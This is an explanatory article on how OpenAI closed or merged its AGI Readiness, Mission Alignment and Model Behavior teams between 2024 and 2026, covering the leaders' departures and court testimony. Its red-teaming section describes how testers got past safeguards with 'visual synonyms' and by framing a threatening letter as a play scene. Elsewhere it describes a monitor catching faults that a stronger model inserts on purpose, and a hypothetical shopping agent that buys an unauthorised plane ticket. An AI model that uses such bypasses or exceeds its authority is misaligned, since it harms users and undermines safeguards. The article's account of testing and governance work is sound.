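# OpenAI's AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Model Behavior teams, 2024 to 2026

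## What were the three teams, and what kind of work did they do?

OpenAI is a Californian artificial intelligence company best known for the chatbot ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. By December 2026 more than 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT every week, according to company figures reported by Bloomberg and cited in DoNews (2026). Between October 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI closed three small teams or folded them into larger ones: AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Model Behavior. Each dealt in a different way with whether the company's technology would turn out well for people.

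OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has controlled the business, OpenAI Group, since a restructuring in October 2025. The Group is a public benefit corporation, so it must advance a stated mission and consider the interests of others besides its shareholders. The Foundation owns only 26% of the Group but appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time.

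Both bodies have the same mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on work, not consciousness or likeness to the human mind, and it leaves open who would judge whether a system had met it. Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that the term is misleading because it suggests a single line to cross, and that the team had been working on a scale of levels instead.

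Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, compared the mission statements in OpenAI's tax filings. The filings for 2022 and 2023 referred to AI that "safely benefits humanity", but the 2024 filing, released in November 2025, omitted "safely". Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, reads the change as a sign that OpenAI now ranks profit above safety. OpenAI says its goal stayed the same when the wording changed. The filing alone is weak evidence of a change in priorities, because the shorter wording had been in OpenAI's Charter for years, next to a promise to try to build "safe and beneficial AGI".

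### Four kinds of work

OpenAI uses the word "safety" broadly. In an essay on AI progress, it describes safety as "the practice of enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones", which could cover work as different as mathematics and parental controls. Four narrower terms distinguish the teams better.

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what people intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. For example, a researcher might have a weaker model check computer code from a stronger one and count how often it misses a fault the stronger model inserted deliberately. The result helps show how far people can trust an automatic checker, which they need to know because they will not be able to read everything such systems produce.

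Safeguards are measures that stop people from misusing a model or coming to harm through it, such as filters, usage rules and monitoring. The company newsletter that carried *Introducing Our Chief Futurist* in February 2026 gave two examples, parental controls and age prediction. An age prediction system estimates whether a user is a minor and, if so, turns on stricter protections. Engineers can build this system without changing the underlying model.

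Post-training turns a model that predicts text into an assistant. After its first training, a model given a question may well continue with another question. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers. People or other models then rate competing answers, a separate "reward model" learns to predict those ratings, and reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher. OpenAI's job advertisement for work on ChatGPT's personality, *Research Engineer / Research Scientist*, lists reward modelling and reinforcement learning among the tools, and emotional intelligence among the subjects. One task for such a researcher would be to build a reward model that scores replies for tact towards an upset user.

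Alignment-adjacent work is work outside alignment research that still bears on whether AI turns out well. It includes policy research, studies of AI's effects on society and decisions about how a model should behave. Brundage has suggested comparing a tax on robots with a tax on computing power, a typical question that an economist can study without working on an AI model.

These kinds of work overlap. Work on a chatbot's personality deals with questions close to alignment but uses post-training methods such as reinforcement learning, which alignment researchers use too.

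### The three teams

According to Fortune (2024), AGI Readiness worked on policies to help OpenAI and society prepare for AGI. Its leader, Brundage, advised the company's executives and board on how ready they were.

The Mission Alignment team existed to promote OpenAI's stated mission, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. OpenAI (2025) described the job of the team's head, Joshua Achiam, as helping the organisation with "defining and evangelizing the mission" on its page for an October 2025 event.

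Model Behavior was a research group that shaped the personality of OpenAI's models, including ChatGPT (TechBriefly, 2025). It worked more closely on the product than the other two teams did, because its results went into the models people use.

| Team | Start | End | Leader | Reported size | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Readiness | Unknown | October 2024 | Miles Brundage | Unknown | Economic Research sub-team to the chief economist; other members to various teams; some projects to Mission Alignment |
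| Mission Alignment | September 2024 | Early 2026 | Joshua Achiam | Six or seven | Members to other teams; Achiam became chief futurist |
| Model Behavior | Unknown | August 2025 (date of the staff memo) | Joanne Jang | About 14 researchers | Post Training team; Jang to a new group, OAI Labs |

"End" in the table means only that the team no longer existed. Its work may have continued, and its members may have stayed at the company.

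Several entries are less certain than they look in a table. Brundage's account of leaving gives neither a founding date nor a headcount for AGI Readiness. He mentions having managed "dozens of people", but that covers six years and includes an earlier team, Policy Research, so it doesn't show how large AGI Readiness was. The only clue to its size is that, until shortly before he left, it contained a sub-team, Economic Research, led by Pamela Mishkin. TechBriefly calls Jang the founding leader of Model Behavior but doesn't say when the team was founded.

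Mission Alignment dates from 25 September 2024, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that Achiam would lead it. On the same day, the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and two senior research leaders said they were leaving. *Sam Altman says it's relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams* (Hetzner, 2024) covers these departures at length. A month later Brundage still wrote of the team that Achiam "is building", so the announcement came before there was much of a team. The end date is also imprecise. Platformer reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team "in recent weeks" and moved seven employees elsewhere, while Data Phoenix put the membership at six or seven.

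The three teams were small relative to the company. Obsolete's *End of an Era* put OpenAI's headcount at 1,700 in October 2024, and even Model Behavior's 14 researchers would have been less than 1% of that.

None of the three was OpenAI's main alignment research team. Mission Alignment's name could suggest that it was, but the team's purpose was to align the company with its mission, not a model with its users' intentions. Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as 'Chief Futurist'*, nonetheless wrote that OpenAI had formed the team to keep its models safe and in line with human values. According to Data Phoenix, OpenAI called the team "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand the mission and the effects of AI. OpenAI had reason to play down the importance of a team it was closing, but the description of Achiam's job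 from the previous October, months before the closure, also supports its account.

Other teams at OpenAI did alignment research. The best known was Superalignment, which worked on controlling future systems far more capable than people. OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024, five months before AGI Readiness. Alignment research continued after all three closures. In April, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* of the need to keep doing "great work on technical alignment". In August, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), citing Wired, described a messy reorganisation of the teams that oversee alignment for the company's most powerful models, which shows that such teams still existed six months after Mission Alignment closed.

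### What fixes a team's position

Two teams with the same job description can run the same test equally well and still have quite different effects, depending on whom they report to, who hears their advice, whether they can delay a release and whether they may publish.

A team's reporting line matters because its manager sets priorities, approves hiring and settles disputes. In July 2026 OpenAI gained a small policy team called Strategic Futures. Its head, Dean Ball, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World* that it would report to the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, whose responsibilities OpenAI listed in 2025 as policy, legal and social impact research. A team under the head of model training would instead report to someone who also has to deliver a model. Critics quoted by The Next Web say that safety staff who report inside research have less structural independence for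 this reason. OpenAI argues that the arrangement involves them in decisions about a model from the start.

A team's work may be meant for people it doesn't report to. Ball expected to work with technical staff, lawyers, policy staff, the company's leadership, and Preparedness, the group that measures and contains catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models. Each of these audiences can act on different things. An engineer can change a training run within a week, while a director can change company policy but will rarely know which training run to ask about. Outsiders can do neither, but they can put pressure on the company, and legislators can write laws.

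Power over a release is the rarest of the four. At OpenAI the clearest example is the Safety and Security Committee, which is a committee of the Foundation's board rather than a staff team. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the terms on which the state did not oppose the restructuring. Under it, the committee can require measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even when a model falls within the company's own risk thresholds. The Group's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. The memorandum does not show how often the committee uses its power. A staff team without such power can still delay a launch by running a test that the company requires every model to pass, or by persuading someone who has the authority.

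People outside OpenAI can check or reuse the work only if the company lets researchers publish it. Ball took the job on the condition that a personal newsletter, social media account and book would not need OpenAI's approval, except on matters such as litigation and unreleased products. The announcement does not extend this freedom to the team's papers. Brundage, who resigned in October 2024, accepted that a company may reasonably review what its researchers publish, but found the constraints had "become too much".

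A hypothetical example shows how the four work together. A company is about to release a model that can speak in any voice, and two of its teams separately test whether a caller could use it to pose as someone's relative and ask for money. The advisory team sits outside the groups that build models, reports to the chief executive and writes for the board. It has no say over the launch date, but it can publish its work after a legal review. The embedded team sits inside the group that trains the model and reports to that group's head. Engineers read its results, and no model can launch without passing its test, but the team isn't allowed to publish its work.

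Each team makes 100 trial calls, and each finds that the model fools 30 listeners. The embedded team's engineers get the result the same afternoon. They retrain the model, the team repeats the test, the figure falls to 5, and the launch is delayed by a week. Nobody outside the group learns about the problem. The head of the group is also responsible for the launch date, and before the next release could quietly raise the number of successful deceptions allowed for a pass from 5 to 20.

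The directors receive the advisory team's memo at their next meeting, when changing the model would already be expensive. They may or may not order a delay. Three months later the team publishes its method, and banks and rival companies start to use it.

Suppose the company then dissolves the advisory team and moves its members into the training group. They may keep making the same trial calls, and their results may reach the engineers sooner. But the board will stop receiving the memo unless somebody arranges another way to send it, and the banks will not see the next version of the test.

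## What did the AGI Readiness team do, and why did it end?

Of the three teams, AGI Readiness most resembled the advisory team in that example, and there is no public evidence that it could delay a launch. OpenAI closed it in October 2024, when Brundage resigned. He explained his resignation at length, but OpenAI did not publicly say why it closed the team instead of finding a new leader.

### From Policy Research to AGI Readiness

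The team grew out of Policy Research, an older group that Brundage also led. He had a doctorate on the social side of science and technology and some experience at the US Department of Energy when he joined OpenAI in 2018 as a research scientist on the Policy team. He then became head of Policy Research and finally Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness. In his post about leaving, Brundage credited both teams with shaping how OpenAI releases its models. He did not say which team did what, but Policy Research probably did the earlier work.

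Rosie Campbell, who later testified in court about the team, came to it by a similar route. She joined OpenAI in mid-2021 to help set up safety policies for its API, the interface through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own software. She then moved to Policy Research, where she worked closely with Brundage. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* wrongly says she joined AGI Readiness in 2021. Campbell's own account, in a 2024 farewell note, differs from TechCrunch's and fits the order of Brundage's jobs.

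### Red teaming and system cards

Brundage's teams started OpenAI's external red teaming programme, in which people from outside the company try to make a system fail or cause harm so that OpenAI can fix the problems before release. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) dates the practice at OpenAI to the launch of the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022.

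Staff begin a testing campaign by deciding what to look for, because that determines whom to recruit. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the risk of a model acting autonomously to gain power. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, it gave more weight to misleading images and bias. Staff then choose which version of the model the testers will use, and each option has drawbacks.

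| Version tested | What testers can learn | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Early model without safeguards | Its basic abilities and risks, in time to guide post-training | How the finished product will behave |
| Model with some safeguards, such as refusals | Whether those safeguards work | The safety of the finished product |
| Nearly finished product | Whether filters and other safeguards around the model work | How well OpenAI enforces its usage rules after launch |
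| Released product | How safe the product is in ordinary use | The chance to fix a problem before users meet it |

The testers also receive instructions and a format for their findings. They usually record what they typed, what the model produced, the type of risk, how serious it is and why they think so. These records let staff turn one person's discovery into a repeatable test. For example, a tester might find that a model refuses to write a threatening letter but will write the same letter as a scene in a play. Staff can have another model generate 500 variations of the request and count how often the tested model writes the letter. If it does so 200 times before retraining and 10 times afterwards, they know roughly how much the retraining helped, and they can run the same test on the next model.

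Some testing campaigns led OpenAI to change its products. Testers of the DALL-E systems got past the block on sexual images with "visual synonyms", requests for innocent things that look like the forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the block before release. Testers of GPT-4o, which can hold a spoken conversation, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked.

Ahmad and colleagues also value outside testers for their independence, since they have fewer conflicts of interest than staff. But OpenAI chooses the testers, the version they see and the findings it publishes. The programme therefore provides expertise, such as a biologist's knowledge of laboratory work, more than it provides an independent check.

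Brundage's teams also led the work on OpenAI's first several system cards, which are documents the company publishes about a model's risks, tests and safeguards. A card may also describe who the red teamers were, which version they tested and which of their findings influenced a decision. Outsiders can use these details to judge whether the testing was thorough, as far as OpenAI's disclosure allows.

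Neither practice depended on the team continuing to exist. Ahmad and colleagues published their account of red teaming in November 2024, a month after Brundage's announcement. Pamela Mishkin of Economic Research was one of its four authors.

### Agents, levels and economics

Brundage was also one of three lead authors of *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper on AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. In it, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues call a system more agentic if it can pursue harder goals, cope with more complex surroundings, adapt better to surprises and do more without human help. For example, a program that plays every board game expertly copes with more complex surroundings than one that plays only chess.

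The paper's central problem is who should be accountable for the harm an agent causes. In one of its examples, a user outside Japan asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the company that built the assistant could have made it ask before paying, the user could have kept control of the money, and the airline could have required a human's consent, so each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues argue that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every direct harm that nobody has compensated, so that somebody always has a reason to prevent it.

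They propose seven practices, most of which are easy to picture in the cheesecake case:

- The companies test whether the assistant is reliable enough to go shopping at all.
- The assistant needs the user's approval before it spends money.
- By default, it asks a question when a request is unclear.
- The user can see what it is doing and why.
- A second, automatic system watches for strange purchases.
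- A seller can trace the assistant to a responsible person.
- The user can stop it at any moment.

These practices have drawbacks. A user who must approve every small purchase saves little time, and an automatic monitor sees private information. Shavit and colleagues listed such difficulties as open questions and made no firm recommendation on how the law should assign responsibility. Alongside the paper, OpenAI offered research grants of $10,000 to $100,000 each for work on the effects and safety of agents.

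The paper was only partly the work of AGI Readiness. It has 16 authors, including Campbell and Mishkin, and its first author, Yonadav Shavit, was on a team called Policy Planning, according to *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems* (2024), OpenAI's page for a talk on the research. The talk's host introduced the research as the work of OpenAI's global affairs team.

Agents are also the middle level of the "levels of AI" framework that Brundage's team was developing when he left. OpenAI shared a five-level scale with its staff in July 2024, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024). From lowest to highest, the levels are chatbots, which hold a conversation; reasoners, which solve problems as well as people do; agents, which take actions; innovators, which help to invent things; and AI that does the work of a whole organisation. OpenAI's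 leaders told staff that its systems were still chatbots but "on the cusp" of becoming reasoners.

A scale like this helps with planning because planners can tie each precaution to an ability. For example, rules about approving purchases become necessary once systems can buy things, whether or not anyone considers those systems AGI. But the July 2024 version left important questions open. Goldman (2024) asked in the headline of *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* where AGI was. Axios noted that none of the levels referred to systems acting on their own initiative, and that "human-level problem solving" might be as hard to define as AGI. Brundage hoped that he and OpenAI would publish a paper on the framework "before long".

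Brundage wrote less about what the Economic Research sub-team had produced. The agents paper has a section on job losses and on agents spreading unevenly, and he listed AI's economic effects among his own interests. He expected AI to automate work that people can do remotely before other work, and he worried about people who badly need a job. In the longer run he hoped nobody would have to work for a living, but he thought politics and culture were unprepared for that.

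Campbell later said in court that the team had also been particularly concerned about concentrations of power, in which a few companies control a disproportionate share of AI capability (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). An AI company has a conflict of interest on this subject because it may be one of those companies.

### The team's position in the company

Brundage thanked his managers without naming them, so the team's reporting line is unclear. He described his job as advising OpenAI's executives and board. The advice is not public, so outsiders cannot check how often they followed it.

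AGI Readiness could influence a release through this advice, and Brundage's teams had done so earlier through red teaming and system cards. A separate body, the Deployment Safety Board, formally reviewed new models. OpenAI also reviewed its researchers' writing before publication. Brundage had helped write several versions of the publication policy, so he had some influence over the rules he later found too restrictive.

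When the team closed, its access to the company's leaders was probably the hardest thing to preserve. Researchers who move to another team can continue their unfinished papers there, but they lose any standing invitation to advise the board.

### Two kinds of readiness

In his last role, Brundage began to distinguish between OpenAI's readiness to manage increasingly powerful AI responsibly and the world's readiness to manage it, partly by regulating OpenAI and its competitors. He used "ready for AGI" as shorthand for being able to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable systems safely, securely and for people's benefit.

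Some of Brundage's recommendations addressed gaps in the US government's capacity to deal with AI. He wanted Congress to fund the US AI Safety Institute properly so that the government could think more clearly about AI policy. He also wanted more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, so that the government would know where advanced AI chips went after leaving the country.

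The two kinds of readiness affect each other. Two companies might both prefer to test a new model for three months, but if neither can see how much testing the other does, both may stop after one month because each suspects its rival will do the same and launch first. Brundage feared that companies across the industry would cut corners in this way, and he thought regulation could reduce the problem. If he was right, even a well-run company may not be able to become ready on its own.

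He wrote in October 2024 that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" (frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models), and that the world was not ready either. He added that OpenAI's leaders would not find this controversial, and that being ready is different from being on track to be ready in time.

Brundage did not say whether OpenAI was on track. He thought that would depend on how its safety and security culture developed, how regulation changed companies' incentives, and how difficult safety turned out to be. He saw recent additions to OpenAI's board as a step in the right direction, but thought the remaining gaps were large enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career.

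Obsolete, a newsletter critical of OpenAI, called this clarification "less than reassuring". It is worrying if a company's leaders agree that they are unprepared for what they are trying to build. But Brundage's verdict covered every frontier lab, so it is not evidence that OpenAI was doing worse than its competitors.

### Why Brundage left

Brundage gave three connected reasons for leaving and said that he could not easily rank them.

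One reason was that he wanted time to study subjects the job left no time for, and more freedom to publish. OpenAI had become so prominent that its publications had to satisfy many different reviewers. He did not name a paper that the company had blocked. Fortune compared his complaint with a 2023 dispute in which Altman criticised the board member Helen Toner for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company. That dispute suggests that critical research could cause trouble at OpenAI, but it is little evidence of how the company treated its own researchers' drafts, because Toner was not a member of staff.

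Brundage also left because he wanted to be more independent. He accepted that working at OpenAI had probably biased him, and thought people were right to be suspicious of policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. He particularly wanted to persuade governments that AI was improving quickly. People often dismiss that claim as hype when it comes from an AI company, so he expected to be more convincing from outside.

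He also felt he had done much of what he came to do. He had already told the executives and board "a fair amount" about the gaps in OpenAI's readiness, and he thought he could do more for the world's readiness outside the company.

Obsolete quoted a social media user who doubted this last reason, arguing that Brundage was unlikely to run out of advice and must have concluded that nobody was listening. This is possible, but his post contains a simpler explanation. Half of his subject was the world's readiness for AGI, and a company's adviser is badly placed to tell governments how to regulate that company.

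Obsolete also found the timing suspicious, because OpenAI was reportedly planning to become a for-profit public benefit corporation to keep $6.6 billion of new investment. Brundage had worried about OpenAI's for-profit arm when it began in 2019, though he later came to accept it. His post on leaving does not mention the restructuring. Obsolete suggested he might have withheld some criticism to avoid discouraging safety-minded people from joining OpenAI, but accepted that he might simply have had few complaints.

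Brundage praised OpenAI as "an exciting place for many kinds of work", welcomed its growing investment in safety culture and recommended working there to most people who had the chance. He was a little more critical in his farewell message to colleagues, which Obsolete published in full. Some colleagues had told him they were sad to lose someone willing to raise concerns. He replied that speaking up usually has milder consequences than people expect, and that staff had a duty to do it because OpenAI would make bad decisions if it gave in to groupthink. Some of his colleagues seem to have found it harder to speak up than he did.

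Brundage wrote in his post that OpenAI had offered to support his planned nonprofit work with funding, free use of its API and early access to new models. The company had also assured him that it would not review his publications in return. He appreciated the offer but had not decided whether to accept, because the support could make him less independent, or make him seem so. Early access would show him what new models could do before the public knew, but relying on it would give him a reason not to annoy OpenAI.

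An OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that the company would "fully support" Brundage's decision to do policy research outside industry and was grateful for his contributions, according to NBC DFW's version of the report. The spokesperson also expected him to raise the quality of policymaking in industry and government. These comments did not contradict his verdict on readiness or explain what would happen to the team.

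### Why nobody replaced him

The post that announced Brundage's resignation also announced the end of the team. Economic Research would move to Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, and the other members and some projects would move elsewhere in the company. OpenAI gave no reasons for the closure, according to heise online's *Artificial General Intelligence*.

Brundage's reasons for leaving don't explain why the team ended. He thought some policy research is better done outside a company, and that this is true more often of policy research than of safety or security work. That explains why one researcher would leave, but he added that OpenAI needed some people inside it to push for good policy positions, which if anything favours keeping a small team.

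The team may have ended because it depended heavily on Brundage, a senior adviser whose relationships with executives would not automatically pass to a successor. OpenAI's leaders may also have thought that Mission Alignment, announced a month earlier, covered similar work. Economic Research was an obvious team to place under the chief economist once the company had one. Brundage wrote that Economic Research had been part of AGI Readiness "until recently", so AGI Readiness may have begun to break up before he announced his departure.

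A less friendly explanation is that OpenAI's leaders no longer wanted a group whose job was to tell them what they lacked. Obsolete saw Brundage's exit as part of a longer-running loss of safety-minded staff. It checked four papers he had co-written in 2019 and 2020 and found that only five of the 29 authors who had worked at OpenAI at the time were still there. Obsolete acknowledged that many people leave any technology company in four or five years. The count also doesn't show why this team closed, and no public document settles that question.

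### Campbell's note and testimony

Campbell left OpenAI soon afterwards, in late 2024. She had worked on tests for dangerous abilities, the governance of agents and the question of whether AI systems might be sentient. In a farewell note to colleagues, she wrote that she could pursue the company's mission more effectively elsewhere now that Brundage had gone and the team had closed. She thanked OpenAI for supporting "the neglected, slightly weird kind of policy research" that becomes important if AI transforms the world, but she could no longer see a place to do it there.

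The note shows a limit to redistributing a team. OpenAI gave the team's members the chance to find other jobs in the company, but a job in another team comes with that team's priorities. Campbell also wrote that some of the changes at OpenAI over the previous year had unsettled her. She reminded colleagues that the mission was not simply to build AGI, and asked them to consider that their approach to safety might not be enough for much more powerful systems.

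In April 2025 Campbell was one of 12 former employees who asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Fortune (2025) reported. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich themselves. His lawyers called Campbell as a witness at the trial, and she testified in Oakland, California, on 7 May 2026.

According to TechCrunch, Campbell said that OpenAI was "very research-focused" when she joined and that people there often talked about AGI and safety. Over time, she said, it became more like a product-focused company. As an example, she said that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had released a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. She did not think this model was very dangerous, but she worried that a company that lets people skip a review when little is at stake may be unable to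 enforce it when the models are more powerful.

Campbell said that about half of her team left OpenAI instead of taking another job there, according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*. This is the best available evidence of how much experience the company lost, but it gives only a proportion, not a headcount.

Under cross-examination by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell agreed that the company probably needed a great deal of money to build AGI, TechCrunch reported. This supports OpenAI's case for selling products. She also accepted that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI had a better approach to safety than xAI, Musk's AI company. That weakens Musk's position as a defender of safety, but it does not show that OpenAI was doing enough.

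Campbell was less willing to agree that the mission required so much computing power. According to The Mendocino Voice, she said that commercial products needed it, but that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". This is consistent with her answer about money, because an organisation could in principle work towards the mission through research, advice or campaigning, without building AGI. She added that building superintelligence without the right safety measures would not fit the mission of the organisation she had joined.

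The court also heard that Campbell had signed the staff letter calling for Altman's return after the board dismissed him in November 2023. She explained that she had feared OpenAI would fall apart and its staff would move to Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Her signature therefore did not mean she approved of Altman's safety record.

Superalignment had been gone since May 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported at the time, before AGI Readiness closed. The Mendocino Voice reported that Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that both teams were to close, which makes it look as if they closed together.

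Campbell was a witness for one side, but the main part of her account predates her involvement in the case. She wrote in 2024 that she saw no place at OpenAI for her kind of research. Her broader claim, that the company had moved from research towards products, rests more on her impressions. Later that month the jury sided with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk knew of the for-profit plans and sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). That argument did not require the jury to decide whether Campbell was right about safety. Musk said that he would appeal.

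## What was the Mission Alignment team for?

Mission Alignment began on 25 September 2024, when Sam Altman gave Joshua Achiam the new post of Head of Mission Alignment in one sentence of a note to OpenAI's staff, according to the copy of the note on Coinlive. Mira Murati had resigned as chief technology officer that day, and most of the note dealt with her departure and those of Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research. Altman wrote that the three had decided separately and on friendly terms, according to Axios' *CTO Mira Murati leaves OpenAI as other execs depart* (2024). In the Coinlive copy, he also put Mark Chen in charge of research alongside the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

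Achiam was to report to Altman and work across the company to get "all pieces (and culture) right" so that OpenAI could succeed at its mission. The sentence describing his job included nothing about a team, a budget or the power to overrule other managers.

Achiam had joined OpenAI as an intern in 2017 and become a research scientist in AI safety. His early research was on safe exploration, or how a system that learns by trial and error can avoid dangerous errors while it learns. He also had a reputation for standing up to powerful people. According to 秦 (2026), in *任期不足半年，OpenAI首席未来学家宣布将离职*, Achiam testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that Musk had once called him a jackass in front of colleagues during an argument about AI safety. Several colleagues thanked him afterwards, including Dario Amodei, who now runs the rival company Anthropic. He also received a golden donkey inscribed with a message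 to remain a jackass for safety.

The appointment came when outsiders had reason to doubt how far the mission still bound the company. Hetzner wrote the next day that OpenAI was planning to remove the nonprofit's control over the business while raising money at a reported valuation of $150 billion. A spokesman had said that the nonprofit was "core" to the mission and would continue to exist, but had not said what it would do. Altman may have wanted someone to keep the company to its purpose through this change, or to reassure staff and the public about it, and his note is compatible with both.

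### Aligning a company

Alignment researchers try to make a model do what people intend. Aligning a company with a mission means making its decisions serve that mission, and a company can succeed at one while failing at the other.

Suppose OpenAI built a reading tutor for children, and it followed the teacher's instructions and told the truth in all 1,000 trial lessons. The company could still charge $500 a pupil, so that only rich schools bought it, or launch it before teachers had any say in how it would be used. The model would not be at fault, but a technology for rich schools hardly "benefits all of humanity". Another company might give its tutor to every school in the world and later discover that it makes up facts when it is unsure of an answer.

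Achiam came to think that the two tasks were connected. He said in *Event Replay* (2026), a recorded talk for the OpenAI Forum, the company's community for outside experts, that he had started on the technical side of safety. Over time he realised that an algorithm cannot settle some questions about what is safe, because the answer depends on which risks society is willing to accept. In his account, people first tell each other which outcomes they feel good or bad about, then gradually turn those views into specifications that everyone agrees on, and engineers build technology that meets them. For example, parents might agree to accept a tutor that remembers a child's mistakes but not one that shares them with advertisers, and engineers could then build a tutor and test it against those requirements.

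A company's alignment is harder to check than a model's, because nobody can run a corporate decision 1,000 times and count the failures. The mission is also broad enough to support opposite choices. A manager could defend delaying a product as caution that benefits humanity, or defend launching it because access does. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, made a similar argument in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025), a Forum event about the company's restructuring. He said that the companies with the most capable models will determine safety standards, so OpenAI's ability to raise money and stay at the frontier also matters for safety. This may be partly true, but by this reasoning almost any commercial success serves the mission. Someone whose job is to keep the company to its mission therefore needs either the authority to reject such arguments or enough independence to dispute them openly.

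### Sixteen months of work

Little is public about what the team did between September 2024 and early 2026. OpenAI has briefly described the team's purpose, and Achiam discussed his own work at public events, but there is no public list of the team's members or projects.

The team inherited some projects from AGI Readiness when Brundage left, though it isn't clear which. In February 2026, Achiam said that as head of Mission Alignment he had concentrated on how AI might affect international security, how philanthropies could use AI to help people, and new kinds of risk that existing safety frameworks might not cover. The work on security and new risks would also have suited AGI Readiness, so some of it may have come from there.

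The work with charities is the easiest to trace. At the 2025 event, Achiam described the 1,000 Nonprofit Jam, which OpenAI had run in many cities to help charities find uses for AI. Teachers told him they used AI to prepare lesson materials, and small charities hoped it would let them do more with few staff. He vaguely recalled someone using AI for research on overfishing in a place that depended on fishing. OpenAI was also talking to large philanthropies about adapting its tools to their work. The event's host, Natalie Cone, credited Achiam's team with philanthropic collaborations and a recent meeting of university faculty.

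There is much less evidence of the team's work inside the company, although Altman had put that first in his note. Achiam and Kwon mentioned appearing together at a few internal events. This fits OpenAI's later description of the team as helping employees understand the mission, but it doesn't show that the team changed the culture or any particular decision.

Achiam's best documented work was his public defence of the restructuring in October 2025, in the same week that OpenAI announced its new structure. He stressed that the nonprofit would still govern the business and that the board's Safety and Security Committee would still put the mission first. He acknowledged that the committee wasn't "a new unlock", since it already existed, but he valued its survival.

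Achiam was more enthusiastic about the new structure's funding. The Foundation now held a stake in the business worth about $130 billion and had promised to spend $25 billion, initially on health and on helping society cope with AI. He said the nonprofit would have waited a long time for large sums under the old structure, but could now begin its charitable work as the technology took effect. More capital would also buy more computing power, which the safety teams had told him they needed for experiments. He described the old structure as idealistic but "creakier than any of us had anticipated", and the new one as at least as good for the mission and much easier to work with.

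These arguments are reasonable, but Achiam was supporting a decision OpenAI had already made, at an event it hosted. It is not public whether he had argued for different terms beforehand. Asked about common misconceptions, he said that critics doubted the company's motives when "we are in fact totally sincere". His official biography gave him the task of "evangelizing" the mission, so one would expect him to say this, and it would be awkward for him to tell the public that OpenAI was failing at that mission.

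An audience member asked how OpenAI kept the demands of shipping products from crowding out long-term research, which is close to the main purpose of a head of mission alignment's job. Achiam replied that OpenAI had organised its research so that some people worked on releases while others could spend a year or two on an idea without having to produce an immediate result. He credited the research staff, rather than his own team, with working this out over time.

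### The confusion with alignment research

Since the job title first appeared, many people have mistaken Mission Alignment for OpenAI's alignment research team or for the successor to Superalignment. Soon after Altman's note, a commentator on an AI safety forum criticised OpenAI's choice of a new head of AI alignment, then withdrew the criticism after reading the job description.

The mistake recurred when the team closed. Panda's description of a team that kept models safe and in line with human values closely resembles OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment*, which describes a team that works to make the company's AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". But the advertisement is for a different team, called Alignment, whose researchers develop methods for making AI follow human intent, including in hostile or high-stakes situations. Reporters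 who looked for an official description of the closed team probably found this one and assumed that the two teams were the same.

The advertisement shows that they were not, since it describes technical work on AI systems, whereas Mission Alignment explained the company's purpose and worked with charities. Another OpenAI advertisement, *Research Program Manager, Alignment*, also describes the Alignment team as trying to keep increasingly capable systems "controllable, auditable, and safe".

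| | Mission Alignment | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| What it tried to align | The company with its mission | AI systems with human intent |
| Known work | Explaining the mission, outreach to charities, studies of AI's effects | Technical research |
| Before September 2024 | Did not exist | Already under way, for example in Superalignment |
| After February 2026 | Closed | Continued in other teams |

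Altman's note also suggests that the team's purpose was not alignment research. He put Chen and Pachocki in charge of the research organisation and created a separate post for Achiam. In October 2025 Achiam talked about "the safety teams" as separate from his own, saying he had heard their requests for more computing power and admired their results.

The idea that Mission Alignment succeeded Superalignment rests mainly on timing. OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in May 2024 and appointed Achiam four months later. Superalignment worked on controlling very advanced AI, and a real successor would have needed researchers and a lot of computing power for experiments. There is no public sign that Achiam's team of six or seven had that task or those resources.

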